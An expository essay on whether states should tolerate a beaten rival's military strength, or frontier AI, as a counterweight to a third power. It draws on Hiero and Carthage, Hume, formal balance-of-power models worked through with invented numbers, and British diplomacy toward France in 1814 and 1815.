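# Whether States Should Tolerate a Rival's Military or AI Capability to Balance a Third Power

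## The choice and the reasoning behind it

A state that has beaten a rival, or could weaken one, sometimes deliberately leaves it armed because the rival's strength also holds back a third state that the first fears more. Writers on international politics treat this as an application of the balance of power, a term for both a distribution of strength in which no state can dominate all the others and the policy of maintaining that distribution. The reasoning has changed little since the third century BC.

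In 241 BC Rome and Carthage ended a war of twenty-four years. Carthage gave up Sicily, agreed to pay a large indemnity and promised not to make war on Hiero, king of the Greek city of Syracuse. Carthage then fell out with its mercenaries over their pay. More than twenty thousand of them camped outside Tunis, nearly all the Libyan towns joined the revolt, and Carthage fought for its existence for over three years. Although Hiero was an ally of Rome, he sent Carthage help, mostly grain according to Mommsen in *The History of Rome*.

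Polybius, a Greek historian who wrote about a century afterwards, gives the king's reason. Hiero thought that both his throne and his friendship with Rome depended on the survival of Carthage, whose fall would "leave the superior power to work its own will without resistance". Polybius agrees, and adds a general rule that nobody should help to build up a power so great that others cannot resist it, however just the cause. He says in the same passage that the Romans were friendly and were keeping to their treaty, so the argument does not require Rome to be hostile. Hiero worried about what Rome would be able to do to Syracuse once it had no rival in the region. He stayed on Rome's side throughout, and was still its ally when Rome and Carthage went back to war a generation later.

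This passage was the best ancient evidence the Scottish philosopher David Hume used in *Of the Balance of Power* (1752), where he asked whether the idea was a modern invention or only the phrase. He found the practice throughout Greek history. Athens supported Thebes against Sparta until Thebes won the battle of Leuctra, then switched to Sparta's side. The Ptolemies of Egypt backed the Achaean League and later a king of Sparta as a check on Macedon. Rome was harder to fit, since it conquered its neighbours one at a time and never met a general coalition. Hiero was the only prince in Roman history he credited with understanding the principle. Those he said did not included Massinissa, the Numidian king who fought for Rome against Carthage. Hume thought a simple treaty between Massinissa and the Carthaginians would have kept Rome out of Africa.

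That last claim is a guess about what would have happened, and Hume gives little argument for it. He also conceded that rulers in his day followed the maxim much less than theorists praised it. In *David Hume's Balancing Act*, Charette (2020) argues that modern scholars misread him as an early spokesman for a universal, scientific theory of balancing. She reads the essay as historical analysis tied to his criticism of wars over trade. On that reading, Hiero's example shows that an ancient king could reason this way, but not that states generally act on such reasoning or that it works.

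### Three states and four policies

A state that fears a third power's dominance must choose whether to weaken its rival's forces or tolerate them. Suppose it can weaken them at a sacrifice it is willing to make. It would then have less to fear from the rival, but it might have more to fear from the third power, which could move troops away from the rival's border and attack the state without worrying about how the rival would respond. Tolerating the rival's forces makes sense when the added danger from the third power would outweigh the reduced danger from the rival.

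A rival spared for this reason is a counterweight, a state whose strength limits what the third power can do, whether or not it is anybody's ally. The treaty of 241 BC bound Carthage not to make war on Hiero, and Polybius counts him among the allies who helped it during the revolt, but he mentions no promise by Carthage to defend Syracuse against Rome. For Hiero's purpose, it was enough that Carthage survived. The capability a rival keeps may be an army, a nuclear arsenal, the industry behind them or, in the most recent version of the question, frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

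"Balance of power" has several meanings. Campbell and Burns, in an encyclopedia article on the term, complain that it has been more useful in polemic than in analysis because it mixes a description (states tend towards equilibrium) with a norm (statesmen ought to preserve one). Defense Priorities' *The balance of power*, a paper from an American think tank, distinguishes two more senses, the distribution of power, whatever it is, and a roughly even distribution. It also notes that advocates of American primacy speak of a "favorable" balance when they mean a marked imbalance. The argument for sparing a rival requires only that no state be able to dominate the rest, not that states be equally strong. It does not support a state that spares one rival in order to dominate everyone itself.

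Four policies tend to go under the name of tolerating a rival, and they differ in what they ask of the chooser.

The least demanding option is for the victor to leave the rival's surviving forces in place. Rome did roughly this in 241 BC. Under the terms Polybius records, Carthage gave up territory and money but faced no limit on its army or fleet.

A victor that permits its rival to rearm goes further, since it could block the recovery but does not. The rival's strength grows after the decision, so the victor has to guess how large a force it is accepting.

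A state that helps a rival arm spends its own resources and shares responsibility for the result, but it gains some say over what the rival acquires. Hiero came closest to this policy, although he supplied grain for a war effort rather than weapons.

An alliance adds promises about future conduct, usually including a promise to fight. It can also defeat the purpose of balancing. Philip V of Macedon stayed out of the second war between Rome and Carthage until he saw Hannibal winning, then agreed to help Carthage conquer Italy in exchange for later help in Greece. Hume had some reason to call the treaty absurd, since Philip was strengthening the side that already looked likely to dominate.

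An argument that justifies one of these policies often does not justify the next. To justify leaving a rival's army alone, a state need only show that destroying it would make matters worse. To justify arming the rival, it must also show that the rival would be too weak without help. An alliance makes sense only if each side can believe the other's promises. The policies also differ in how easily a state can reverse them. For example, withdrawing permission to rearm does not remove the weapons the rival has already acquired.

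### Telling a balancing motive from other motives

States spare their enemies for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with a third power. Occupation is expensive. A victor may also feel pity, think itself bound by its word, want the enemy as a customer, or fear what would replace the enemy's government. Several of these reasons appear together in the war between Carthage and its mercenaries.

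Rome's leniency in 241 BC came from exhaustion. Polybius says that Lutatius, the Roman commander, welcomed talks because he knew how depleted Rome's resources were. During the later revolt Rome helped Carthage, much as Hiero did. It let its merchants export whatever the city needed, forbade them to supply the rebels, and turned down an invitation to take over Sardinia and an offer of submission from the town of Utica. Their actions alone would not distinguish Rome from Hiero, but Polybius gives them different motives. He explains Rome's conduct by the treaty and by gratitude, because Carthage had released some five hundred traders it had caught supplying the rebels. Balancing would be an odd explanation for Rome anyway, since Rome was the power Hiero wanted to see balanced. The goodwill did not last. At about the time the revolt ended, Rome took Sardinia, threatened war when Carthage objected,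 and charged it a further 1,200 talents for peace.

Fear of chaos is harder to rule out as a motive, even for Hiero. Many of the mutineers had fought in Sicily, and a victorious army of unpaid soldiers in control of Carthage would have been a bad neighbour for Syracuse. Polybius does not mention this fear, but Hiero would have sent the same grain if it had been his reason.

Hume's advice to Britain shows how easily different reasons for restraint can be confused. He wrote that Britain was justified in fighting France but had always pushed its wars too far. It could have had in 1692 the peace it signed in 1697, and in 1743 the terms it accepted in 1748. Hume objected to the public debt Britain took on to pay for the extra years of war. Although his advice can sound like an argument for sparing a rival, France was the dominant power he wanted to contain.

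A case of restraint is relevant to the balancing argument only if there is evidence that the people who decided were thinking about the third power. Otherwise, a state that stopped because it ran out of money would count as a success for the theory. The best evidence is a record made before or during the decision, such as instructions to envoys, minutes or private letters. Public justifications are weaker because the balance of power is a respectable reason to give, and memoirs have the further problem that their writers know how things turned out. Kaplan (1961) argues in *Problems of Theory Building and Theory Confirmation in International Politics* that one can seldom tell whether a state acted from strategy, from ideology or under domestic pressure, and that a belief that seems to explain an action may be a rationalization of it. With so many factors changing at once, almost any explanation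 can be made to fit.

Hiero's case meets this test less clearly than Hume assumed, because the evidence for his motive comes from a historian who wrote long after the king's death and approved of the principle he ascribed to him. Hume goes further with Athens. The Athenians said they had gone over to the defeated Spartans out of generosity, but Hume says their real motive was jealousy of the conquerors. He may be right, but a reader who is free to replace stated motives in this way could interpret any alliance as balancing.

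### The rules of restraint

Two American scholars turned the old maxim into something like a set of rules in the 1950s. Gulick (1955), in *Europe's classical balance of power*, drew on the diplomacy of the coalition against Napoleon. He derives a rule of restraint from the system's aim of preserving several independent states. An equilibrium can last only while its main members survive, so a victor should be moderate with a defeated great power and keep it as a member. Gulick reconstructs this advice from what European statesmen told one another, then examines how far they followed it.

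In *Balance of Power, Bipolarity and other Models of International Systems* and *System and Process in International Politics* (both 1957), the systems theorist Kaplan described an international order of several major states governed by what he called essential rules. One is to "stop fighting rather than eliminate an essential national actor", which loosely means a state that the system cannot do without. Another is to let a defeated essential actor back in as an acceptable partner. This second rule adds to the first, because a victor could spare the loser but still isolate it for decades, leaving it useless to anyone as a future ally.

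Kaplan's rules can be read as either predictions or advice, as he explained in 1961 by comparison with economics. The proposition that a firm expands output until its marginal cost equals the price can be a forecast of what profit-seeking firms do, or an instruction to a firm that wants the most profit. Similarly, his rules are predictions if the states' motives are taken as given, and prescriptions for a state with a certain aim, such as keeping its independence, if the motives are left open. He illustrated the second use with a statesman who must decide whether to limit his gains, so as to keep a possible future ally, or to grab as much as he can now. Even as predictions, the rules concern types of behaviour and give no firm forecast about a particular war, so a victor that destroys its rival does not refute them. The model implies only that if this keeps happening, the system will change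 into a different kind of system.

The descriptive reading has some support. In *Post Victory Alliance Politics*, a research report for NATO, Davis observes that victors rarely divide defeated states among themselves and that the losers usually rejoin the system within years. Balance-of-power theory explains this pattern, but so do the cost of occupation and most of the other motives above.

In *Theoretical systems and political realities*, his 1958 review of Kaplan's book, the economist Kenneth Boulding raised the deeper objection that Kaplan explains neither how states come to accept the rules nor what makes a state essential. Eighteenth-century Poland, he remarked, clearly did not count as essential. Its neighbours partitioned it out of existence in the period that Kaplan's model is supposed to resemble, so the rule protected only those states that the great powers already thought worth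 protecting. Kaplan himself admitted that, as of 1961, no one had derived his rules as each state's best strategy from a model in game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. The rules rested on informal reasoning, and he allowed that there might be no stable best strategy.

The rules can also conflict. Another of Kaplan's rules is to constrain states that want to put a higher authority over the existing ones. It is then unclear whether a defeated revolutionary power should be welcomed back as a member or given extra punishment as a threat. Kaplan raised almost exactly this question in 1961 and left it open.

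### What any such policy has to settle

A ruler who accepts the reasoning still has four things to work out, and Hiero's case gives a glimpse of each.

One condition is that the rival's strength must be directed at the third power. The rival may prefer to use it against the state that tolerated it, or to make terms with the third power and share the gains. Hiero could be fairly confident that Carthage would do neither, since it had just lost a long war to Rome, and Sicily with it.

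How much power the rival keeps matters as much. Carthage survived the revolt but was so weakened that it gave up Sardinia without a fight, so for some years it was hardly a counterweight to Rome. Two decades later Hannibal was in Italy, and Hume describes the war that followed as a contest for universal empire. If Carthage had won, Syracuse would have faced a dominant Carthage instead of a dominant Rome.

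A weak rival will promise almost anything, but it may not find the promise worth keeping once it has recovered. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Hiero's only answer to it seems to have been Rome's protection, which he was trying to depend on less.

The last consideration is whether the state can reverse its choice if it has judged wrongly. A victor with an army still in the field can resume the war, but its rival will have had time to rebuild. Hiero had sent grain, and Mommsen says he had no power to prevent Rome and Carthage from falling out again.

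## Why a third power can make an enemy's strength worth keeping

Kaplan left open whether a purely selfish state would ever follow his rules of restraint. Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, answered that it sometimes would, under strong assumptions. The leaders in their model want as many resources as they can get, but they want their country to survive even more. This is enough to stop them from eliminating certain enemies, even though they have no attachment to the system or loyalty to allies.

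### Which states survive

In the model, states compete for resources, and each state's resources also determine its strength in war. A group of states that holds more than half of the total is a winning coalition, which can defeat all the other states and take their resources. It is a minimum winning coalition if losing any one member would leave it unable to win.

A state is essential if it can turn some losing coalition into a winning one by joining it, or equivalently, if it belongs to at least one minimum winning coalition. This definition answers Boulding's objection to Kaplan, and readers can check the answer with arithmetic.

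Niou and Ordeshook's example has five states with 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units. The total is 300, so a coalition needs more than 150 to win. The largest state can win with any single partner, since even a partner with 40 brings it to 160. The four smaller states have 180 together and can win without it, but only if all four join, since losing even a 40-unit state leaves them with 140. Every state therefore belongs to some minimum winning coalition, which makes all five essential.

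Suppose instead that four states have 120, 100, 70 and 10. Any two of the larger three together have more than 150, while the smallest state and any one of them together have less. No coalition needs the smallest state's help to pass 150, so that state is inessential.

Niou and Ordeshook prove that all states survive if and only if all of them are essential. Their argument depends on what leaders expect to happen after a state is eliminated. Suppose that, in the five-state example, the largest state and one of the 50-unit states plan to destroy a 40-unit state and divide its resources. The partner cannot let the largest state take more than 30 units, because the largest state would then have more than half of the total and could defeat everyone. But the threatened state can hand over 30 units itself. The largest state then gets as much as its partner would have allowed, without a war, and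 the threatened state survives with 10. The threatened state might also escape by forming a different winning coalition. The inessential state in the four-state example can do neither, because its 10 units would bring the largest state only to 130 and no other state needs it as an ally.

A state can survive in this sense and still lose most of its resources, as the threatened state did when it gave up three-quarters of what it had. Niou and Ordeshook therefore distinguish system stability, in which every state can guarantee its existence, from resource stability, in which every state can also keep its current resources. They prove that a distribution is resource stable only if one state has exactly half of the total. The others can then match that state but not defeat it, and none of them will help it take anything, because one more unit would make it dominant. If three states have 100 each,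 any two can threaten the third, which would have to give 50 to one of them to be safe.

A selfish state has reason not to eliminate an essential enemy, but the theorem about survival gives it no reason to leave the enemy's resources alone.

### How much strength the rival must keep

In Niou and Ordeshook's model, the winners take over all the loser's resources, so the total never changes. But a state that disarms a beaten rival often gains nothing usable, because it disbands the army and scraps the weapons, which shrinks the total. The example below adapts the model to allow for this loss, using invented numbers.

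Suppose the third power has 140 units of strength, the victor 90 and the beaten rival 70. No state has more than half of the total of 300, but any two together do. If the victor destroys all of the rival's strength, the total falls to 230. The third power's 140 units are now more than half, so it dominates the victor without having gained any strength.

To avoid this, the victor and the rival must together match the third power's 140 units. The victor has 90, so the rival must keep at least 50. In general, the victor should leave the rival at least enough strength to make up the difference between the third power's strength and its own.

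| Strength left to the rival | Total | Half of the total | Third power's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 300 | 150 | 47% |
| 50 | 280 | 140 | 50% |
| 30 | 260 | 130 | 54% |
| 0 | 230 | 115 | 61% |

The victor could therefore destroy up to 20 of the 70 units. If exactly 50 remain, the third power has half of the total and no power can take anything from another, but there is no margin for error.

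If the victor could absorb the rival's 70 units instead of destroying them, it would have 160 of the 300 and, as the dominant state, would need no counterweight. Even if it took over 50 units and destroyed the other 20, it would draw level with the third power. So the argument for sparing a rival applies to strength that the victor can destroy but cannot take over, such as soldiers who would refuse to serve a conqueror. Captured territory and factories, however, might go on producing for the new owner. The third power would have every reason to prevent such a takeover, and could do so together with the rival, since the two have 210 units between them.

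The victor could also close the gap by building up its own forces from 90 to 140. It would then need no help from the rival, assuming it could afford the build-up and the third power did not expand its own forces in response.

The rival's strength can help the victor before any war starts, even without an alliance. Özgüler (2013), in *Conflictual Peacetime International Politics*, models states that divide their resources among potential opponents in peacetime. If there is no hegemon and all states cautiously try to maximise their security, they settle into an equilibrium in which any two states direct equal amounts against each other. In the only such division for the three states above, the third power directs 80 units at the victor and 60 at the rival, and each directs the same amount back. The victor and the rival each direct their remaining 10 units at the other. The rival's survival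 therefore occupies 60 units that the third power could otherwise direct at the victor.

If the rival has only 50 units, the third power directs 50 at it and 90 at the victor, and the two weaker states have nothing left to direct at each other. Below 50, no such division exists, because the third power always has some strength that nobody can match. Özgüler's model therefore gives the same threshold by a different argument. It also gives the victor a reason not to reduce the rival all the way to 50. When the rival has 70 units, the victor faces 80 from the third power and 10 from the rival. When the rival has 50, the victor faces 90 from the third power alone. Destroying the 20 units therefore doesn't reduce the total strength directed at the victor, but it does use up the victor's margin for error.

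### Why partners may not divide the rival between them

So far the victor has been deciding alone, but the third power might propose that they destroy the rival together and split its resources. One split looks safe for both. If the third power takes 10 units and the victor takes 60, each ends up with 150 and neither dominates. If both could be certain that the other would keep to this bargain, they would destroy the rival.

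Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, studied what happens when nobody can enforce such bargains. In his game, states move in turn, each knowing the others' earlier moves. When two states attack a third, the victim can concentrate its forces against one of them, which leaves the other free to absorb the victim's resources. If that state gets more than half of all resources, the attacker facing resistance will be its next victim, so at some point that attacker does better to change sides and defend the state it was attacking. In the example, the third power would need only 10 more units to reach half, so the victor would have to switch very early.

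How much the victim has left depends on how quickly the unopposed attacker can absorb resources compared with how long the other states need to redirect theirs. Wagner calls this version of the result somewhat artificial. He cares more about the general point that states often stay independent because their enemies cannot stop one another from exploiting the division of the spoils. He suggests the US-Soviet quarrel over dividing Germany as a possible example.

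The rival's enemies may therefore be unable to make binding commitments to each other, and this can protect the rival. Wagner accordingly finds that states may become less safe when they get better at making binding agreements. The political scientist William Riker's earlier theory of coalitions assumed that partners could enforce their agreements, and Wagner thinks this assumption is where the theory went wrong as an account of the balance of power.

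Niou and Robert Powell, another game theorist, independently pointed out to Wagner that the victim could buy off the unopposed attacker with a transfer, as in Niou and Ordeshook's model. In the three-state example, the rival would give the third power 10 units and keep 60. Wagner replied that this works only if the other attacker has no chance to respond. If the victor sees the offer in time, it can propose to join the rival against the third power, and both would prefer that to letting the transfer go ahead. Sparing a rival as a counterweight is therefore risky, because whether the rival keeps its strength or gives some of it to the state it is supposed to hold back can depend on who makes the last offer.

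Contrary to much of the earlier literature, Wagner also found that systems of two, three, four or five states can all be stable, and that three is, in a well-defined sense, the most stable number. Niou and Ordeshook's definitions suggest one reason why three might be special. If each of three states has less than half of the total, any two together have more than half, so all three are essential whatever the exact numbers. A fourth state can be inessential, like the one with 10 units above, and in a system of two states, both are safe only if they are exactly equal. Wagner's most stable peaceful distributions are also unequal, so a victor that wants a durable balance need not restore its rival to equality with the third power.

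Niou and Ordeshook later removed enforceable agreements from their theory. In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990), they conclude that there is at least one world in which a balance of power keeps every state sovereign, and they compare that world to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. This refutes the claim that selfish states without a higher authority must destroy one another, but it does not establish that real states resemble those in the model.

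### Why other models find no tendency to balance

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz claimed in 1979 that balances of power tend to form even if some or all states are trying to dominate everyone. *In the Shadow of Power* (Powell 1999) argues that many common claims about how states behave under threat fail when modelled carefully. Powell sees at least three options for a threatened state: shifting its own resources, bargaining with the threatening state, or allying with others. Özgüler reports that Powell found no general tendency to balance when he analysed alignment among three states.

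Part of the disagreement with Niou and Ordeshook is only apparent, because they ask which states survive, while Waltz and Powell ask whether states line up against the strongest. In the five-state example, the strongest state can form a winning coalition with any of the others, so all five can survive even if states often side with the strongest.

The rest of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about war. Niou and Ordeshook assume that the larger coalition always wins, and does so without losses. Powell assumes that fighting causes losses, that strength only improves the odds of winning, and that a state may stand aside while others fight. A simple calculation (not Powell's own model) shows how much these differences matter.

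Suppose the third power attacks the rival, with the original 140, 90 and 70 units. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the strength engaged. The winners take over the losers' resources and divide them in proportion to their own strength, after which the last two states fight it out. The victor has three choices:

- If it joins the rival, their side wins with probability 160/300, and the victor then beats the rival with probability 90/160. Its chance of ending up on top is 30%.
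- If it joins the third power, the corresponding figures are 230/300 and 90/230, which again give 30%.
- If it stands aside, it later faces a single opponent with 210 units, and its chance is 90/300, or 30%.

Balancing has no advantage here, so the choice depends on details that Niou and Ordeshook's model omits. If everyone who fights in the first war loses a tenth of their strength, the victor's chance rises to about 32% if it stands aside and stays at 30% if it joins either side, so it would do best to wait. Joining a side could be better if allied armies were stronger together than separately, or if one partner could expect a better share of the spoils.

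This weakens the case for sparing a rival but does not defeat it. The rule about the gap treats the victor's 90 units and the rival's 50 as if they would be used together, but the rival may prefer to watch the third power attack the victor, for the reason just given. The rival's forces might still deter the third power, which has to consider what the rival would do if an attack on the victor left its own border undefended. This protects the victor only to the extent that the third power believes the rival would take the opportunity.

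Van Belle (1998), in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, tested whether people behave like the players in the stability models. He ran a seven-player simulation of international politics over the internet, which let him collect a very large number of games. He turned four claims from the formal literature into five hypotheses about how the distribution of power relates to the number of players who survive. Tests of two variables at a time gave clear statistical results, but an analysis that combined several variables surprised him, and he proposed further work on both theory and data. Even consistent results would have had limited value for the question here, since players who lose a simulated country risk much less than a government does.

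### What the models leave out

Niou and Ordeshook's model does not account for differences in intentions. Every state in it would take everything if it safely could, so strength alone determines whom to fear. Snyder (1991), in *Alliances, balance, and stability*, compares this with Stephen Walt's view that states respond to threats, which include how aggressive another state seems to be. Considering intentions could reverse the policy in the example. If the third power with 140 units is content with what it has and the rival with 70 wants revenge, the victor may be safer without the rival, even though the numbers have not changed.

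A rival's strength can balance a third power only to the extent that it can reach that power. In *The Geographical Imperatives of the Balance of Power in 3-Country Systems* (1987), Niou and Ordeshook extended their theory to countries whose location makes them better at attack or defence. They found that only particular countries can act as the balancer in a stable system, as Britain did in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and that a central country, such as Germany between 1871 and 1945, faces different pressures from countries on the edge. If only half of the rival's strength in the worked example could reach the third power, its 70 units would count as 35, which is less than the 50 required. The third power would then dominate even if the victor left the rival untouched, so the victor might as well disarm it.

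Uncertainty is a more awkward problem because the rule depends on the difference between two estimates. Özgüler points out that a country's military capability is hard to express as a single number. A warship can move from one sea to another in a day, an army takes far longer, and it is not obvious how to add nuclear weapons to either. He argues that his model needs only a rough ranking of the states and that resources of 1 and 0.9 may hardly differ in practice. This is reasonable for his purposes, but the rule about the gap needs more than a ranking. If the victor estimates the third power's strength at 140 units when it is really 154, the rival has to keep 64 units instead of 50. An error of a tenth in measuring the strongest state becomes an error of more than a quarter in deciding what to leave the rival. The example also holds everyone's strength fixed, so unequal growth could make a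 correct figure obsolete.

A state unsure of another's intentions may also want to wait until it knows more. Savic and Shirkey's *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* (2017) uses the value of delay to help explain how states respond to a rising power. This is another reason a spared rival might do nothing at first, even if it would eventually oppose the third power.

Snyder notes that because Niou and Ordeshook assume war costs nothing, they have no clear reason why states would prefer a peaceful transfer to a conquest. He also knows of no case in which victims appeased an aggressor by giving it half the power in the system. France's surrender in 1940 did not bring Germany close to preponderance, and in his view the surrender of all of Western Europe would not have done so either.

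But if war uses up many resources, a state with more than half of the total may still leave its neighbours alone. In the worked example, a third power that would have to use 100 units to conquer a victor worth 90 has no material reason to try, even after the rival is gone. The victor could then destroy all of the rival's strength without inviting an attack. The case for sparing the rival therefore holds only if the third power could defeat the victor and expect to profit from it.

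## Bringing a beaten power back into the balance: France in 1814 and 1815

At the end of 1814 Britain and Austria had to decide whether they feared Russia enough to want a French army on their side. Their coalition with Russia and Prussia had taken Paris that March and driven Napoleon from the throne. Nine months later Britain and Austria signed a secret alliance with France against Russia and Prussia. The British ministers explained their reasons in letters at the time, which are better evidence than anything that survives for Hiero. *British Diplomacy 1813-1815* (Webster, 1921) collects the main ones.

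### How the victors ranked the dangers

The First Peace of Paris (30 May 1814) was lenient. France gave up Belgium, the left bank of the Rhine and its Italian conquests, but kept roughly its borders of 1792, slightly more than it had held before the Revolution. It paid no indemnity and accepted no foreign garrison. The British letters give little support for the idea that these terms were meant to preserve a counterweight to Russia. In Webster's selection, the earliest instruction to sound out the French about Russia's plans for Poland dates from 7 August, ten weeks after the peace. The terms also helped Louis XVIII, the Bourbon king whom the allies had just restored, which would explain them equally well.

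The quarrel that changed the ranking was over the Duchy of Warsaw, a state Napoleon had made from Polish lands taken from Prussia and Austria. Russian troops now occupied it, and Tsar Alexander I wanted to turn most of it into a kingdom of Poland with himself as king. Prussia would lose much of its old Polish territory and wanted all of Saxony as compensation. Saxony's king had stayed allied with Napoleon until late 1813.

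Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, thought the new frontier would leave Vienna and Berlin exposed. On 11 November he wrote to Lord Liverpool, the prime minister, that he feared "the establishment of Russia in the heart of Germany", where it still had 60,000 men on the Elbe. He expected that if Austria and Prussia distrusted each other, they would give up on Poland and then fight over German territory, which would let Russia settle every question. Britain also had its own reason to want Germany united, since a divided Germany could not shield the Low Countries (Belgium and Holland).

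Alexander answered in his memoranda that the duchy was a necessary weight in the European system and that any Russian aggression would unite all the other powers against Russia. In conversation, he told Castlereagh more bluntly that he had conquered the duchy and had 480,000 men to keep it. Castlereagh replied to the memoranda that the security of states could not depend on confidence in one ruler's character or on how long he lived.

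Metternich, the Austrian foreign minister, was almost as worried about Prussia as about Russia. If Prussia took all of Saxony, it would control the mountain passes into Bohemia. He told Castlereagh on 4 December that Austria was nominally allied with both powers but could expect both to oppose it in every dispute. He might therefore need French support, so he was unwilling to oppose France over Saxony.

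Liverpool, by contrast, feared Russian power less than the fighting that might be needed to limit it. He agreed that Alexander's demands might eventually lead to war, but he wanted two or three years of peace first, so that Louis and the new ruler of the Low Countries could establish themselves. He thought a war before then might revive the revolution and cost the allies everything they had won.

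### What they wanted France to do

Castlereagh's first choice of counterweight was Prussia. He was willing to let it have Saxony if it joined Austria in resisting Russia over Poland, and in October he wanted France to accept the sacrifice of Saxony to unite the two German powers. In November the Duke of Wellington, then in Paris, urged Louis's minister Blacas to order Talleyrand, the French envoy in Vienna, to drop smaller questions and support Castlereagh on Poland. Blacas agreed.

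Castlereagh's plan to use Prussia as a counterweight to Russia failed because Prussia sided with Russia. Alexander had more influence over the king of Prussia than the king's own ministers did, and by 5 December, Castlereagh reported, people regarded the two powers as a single bloc.

On the same day Castlereagh privately suggested an alternative, that Britain and France act together as armed mediators. Wellington would command the troops of Hanover and the Low Countries on the lower Rhine, while the French army gathered near Strasbourg. If war came, Austria and Bavaria, with a reported 600,000 men combined, would face the first attack. Castlereagh called the appearance of a French army in the field "a danger the most serious in itself", but he was sure that France would enter a German war whatever Britain did. He preferred it to enter as Britain's partner, with a public promise not to seek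 its old conquests. France would then be strong enough near the Rhine to threaten Prussia, but would not be allowed to keep anything it took.

The cabinet replied on 23 December. It approved closer relations with France, partly to stop Alexander from buying French support first, but put off any decision about mediation. Liverpool was still asking Wellington about the size and condition of the French army. At about the same time, Blacas explained that Louis could spare only 40,000 men for a proposed expedition against Murat, Napoleon's former marshal, who was still king of Naples. The French government did not dare to use anyone who had served directly under Murat. A week later, France promised almost four times as many men for a much bigger war.

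### The treaty of 3 January 1815

Talleyrand had been asking for an alliance with Britain and Austria, but shortly before Christmas Castlereagh refused, saying that a premature one might make war more likely. He changed his mind after a conference on 31 December, when Hardenberg, the Prussian chancellor, declared that if Prussia still considered the whole of Saxony necessary, Russia and Prussia would treat a refusal to recognise the annexation as tantamount to a declaration of war. Castlereagh protested and drew up a defensive treaty, and by the next day he had gone through it with Metternich and Talleyrand. King's College London's *The Congress of Vienna* credits Talleyrand with proposing the treaty, and the idea was his, but Castlereagh drafted it.

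Britain, Austria and France promised to defend one another if anyone attacked them over the terms of the settlement. Each pledged 150,000 men, though Britain could pay instead of sending soldiers. If war came, the Peace of Paris would still determine the three allies' frontiers, so France could not use a victory to recover Belgium. Talleyrand said he would be very pleased to sign this article.

Castlereagh had no authority for any of this. The cabinet had told him on 27 November that Britain could not go to war over anything then under discussion in Vienna, and Webster remarks that Castlereagh deliberately disobeyed. In a defence sent the day before the signing, Castlereagh argued that the treaty committed Britain to a limited sum of money and might save Austria, "and consequently the Continent". London approved the treaty on 18 January.

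The treaty's part in the compromise that followed is easy to overstate. On 2 January, before anyone had signed it, Castlereagh already understood that Prussia would admit France to the talks on Saxony, and he thought the strong reaction to Hardenberg's threat had shaken the Prussians. The treaty was also secret, so it could not have deterred them unless they knew of it. They did know that France might fight, because Castlereagh had warned them, as he reported on 24 December, that a war over Saxony could bring in a French army to attack Prussia and a Russian one to defend it. He also expected Russia to give Prussia little encouragement, now that Alexander had secured what he wanted in Poland.

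The treaty had a clearer effect on Austria, which became harder to satisfy once it had two allies. By 22 January Castlereagh was taking steps to stop Austria from abusing this advantage, and he needed another week to persuade Metternich. In the final settlement Prussia received about two-fifths of Saxony's population and large territories on the Rhine, while the Saxon king kept the rest of his kingdom. Alexander got his kingdom of Poland, though it was somewhat smaller than he had wanted. France's return to the balance helped to save part of Saxony, but it did little to reduce the gains of Russia, the power Castlereagh feared most.

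### Napoleon's return

Napoleon landed in France on 1 March and entered Paris on the 20th, as regiment after regiment joined him. France, which the victors had spared, was again ruled by the man they had fought, eleven weeks after it had allied with Britain and Austria. In December Liverpool had called Louis's honour "our best security" against a French bargain with Russia. He was trusting Louis personally, which Castlereagh had refused to do with Alexander. Louis kept his word, but he no longer had a government or an army to act on it.

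The old coalition re-formed within days. On 25 March Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia promised 150,000 men each. According to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, they agreed not to stop until Napoleon was unable to try for power again. Two days later Castlereagh warned Wellington that Napoleon had probably learned of the secret treaty. Napoleon sent Alexander a copy, hoping to split the allies, but the tsar stayed in the coalition. This was lucky for Britain and Austria, which now needed the Russian army they had recently planned to fight. If the dispute over Saxony had led to war in January, such a coalition might have been impossible when Napoleon returned.

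Napoleon also offered to keep the peace. A dispatch from Vienna in Hansard describes a letter in which he said he was willing to observe the Treaty of Paris. Louis had accepted the same terms, but the allies did not believe Napoleon would respect them once he felt strong enough to break them. They defeated him at Waterloo on 18 June.

Contemporaries disagreed about whether leniency had caused the disaster. Wellington pointed out that after the first peace the French talked constantly of recovering the left bank of the Rhine, and that the army disliked Louis's government because the government seemed unwilling to fight for that territory. On this view, taking more land would have made things worse. But the peace had also left Napoleon an army to come back to. In a July letter quoted in FutureLearn's *Stability for France after the Battle of Waterloo*, Liverpool expected little from any new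 army made of the same men, and was just as worried about what 40,000 unemployed officers might do. The two diagnoses are compatible, and they suggest that France's army and government were more urgent problems than its borders.

### The harsher peace of 1815

Victory at Waterloo strengthened Britain and Prussia, but they disagreed about what to do next. King's College London's *The Treaty of Paris* notes that the two powers could now dictate terms more easily than at Vienna. The Prussians wanted punitive terms. Liverpool had some sympathy with severity and still doubted the wisdom of forbearance on 11 August, but he accepted Castlereagh's policy before the end of the month.

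Wellington gave his reasons for restraint in a private letter to Castlereagh, also dated 11 August. He conceded that the previous peace had left France too strong for its neighbours, but he thought the allies had no right to take much from France, since Louis had joined their treaty against Napoleon and most of the French had not resisted them. The allies could hardly have reached Paris a fortnight after one battle if the country had opposed them.

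Wellington then argued that large annexations would also be bad policy. If Louis refused to give up territory and appealed to his people, he would unite a divided country against the allies. If Louis agreed, the French would wait for a chance to take the territory back. After the first peace, the allies had already kept half of their promised wartime forces in the field to guard what France had ceded. Wellington doubted that the new provinces would be much use against a national effort to regain them.

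He preferred to occupy some French fortresses for a few years at France's expense. This would give the allies the same military protection as annexation and allow Louis time to form a reliable army. The French would have a reason to keep the peace, since they could expect to get the fortresses back, and the allies could use the time to repair their finances and build fortifications. The Prussian diplomat Humboldt objected that the French occupation of Prussia had been disastrous. Wellington replied that Napoleon had occupied Prussia to plunder it and prepare for another war, whereas this occupation would support the local government. He admitted that France might still be too powerful when the troops left, but expected its neighbours to be much better prepared.

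Wellington does not mention Russia in this letter. He argues for treating a dangerous rival carefully, and his argument would hold even without a third power to balance. The evidence for a balancing motive is strong for the secret treaty and much weaker for the two peace settlements before and after it.

The Second Peace of Paris, signed on 20 November 1815, followed most of Wellington's advice.

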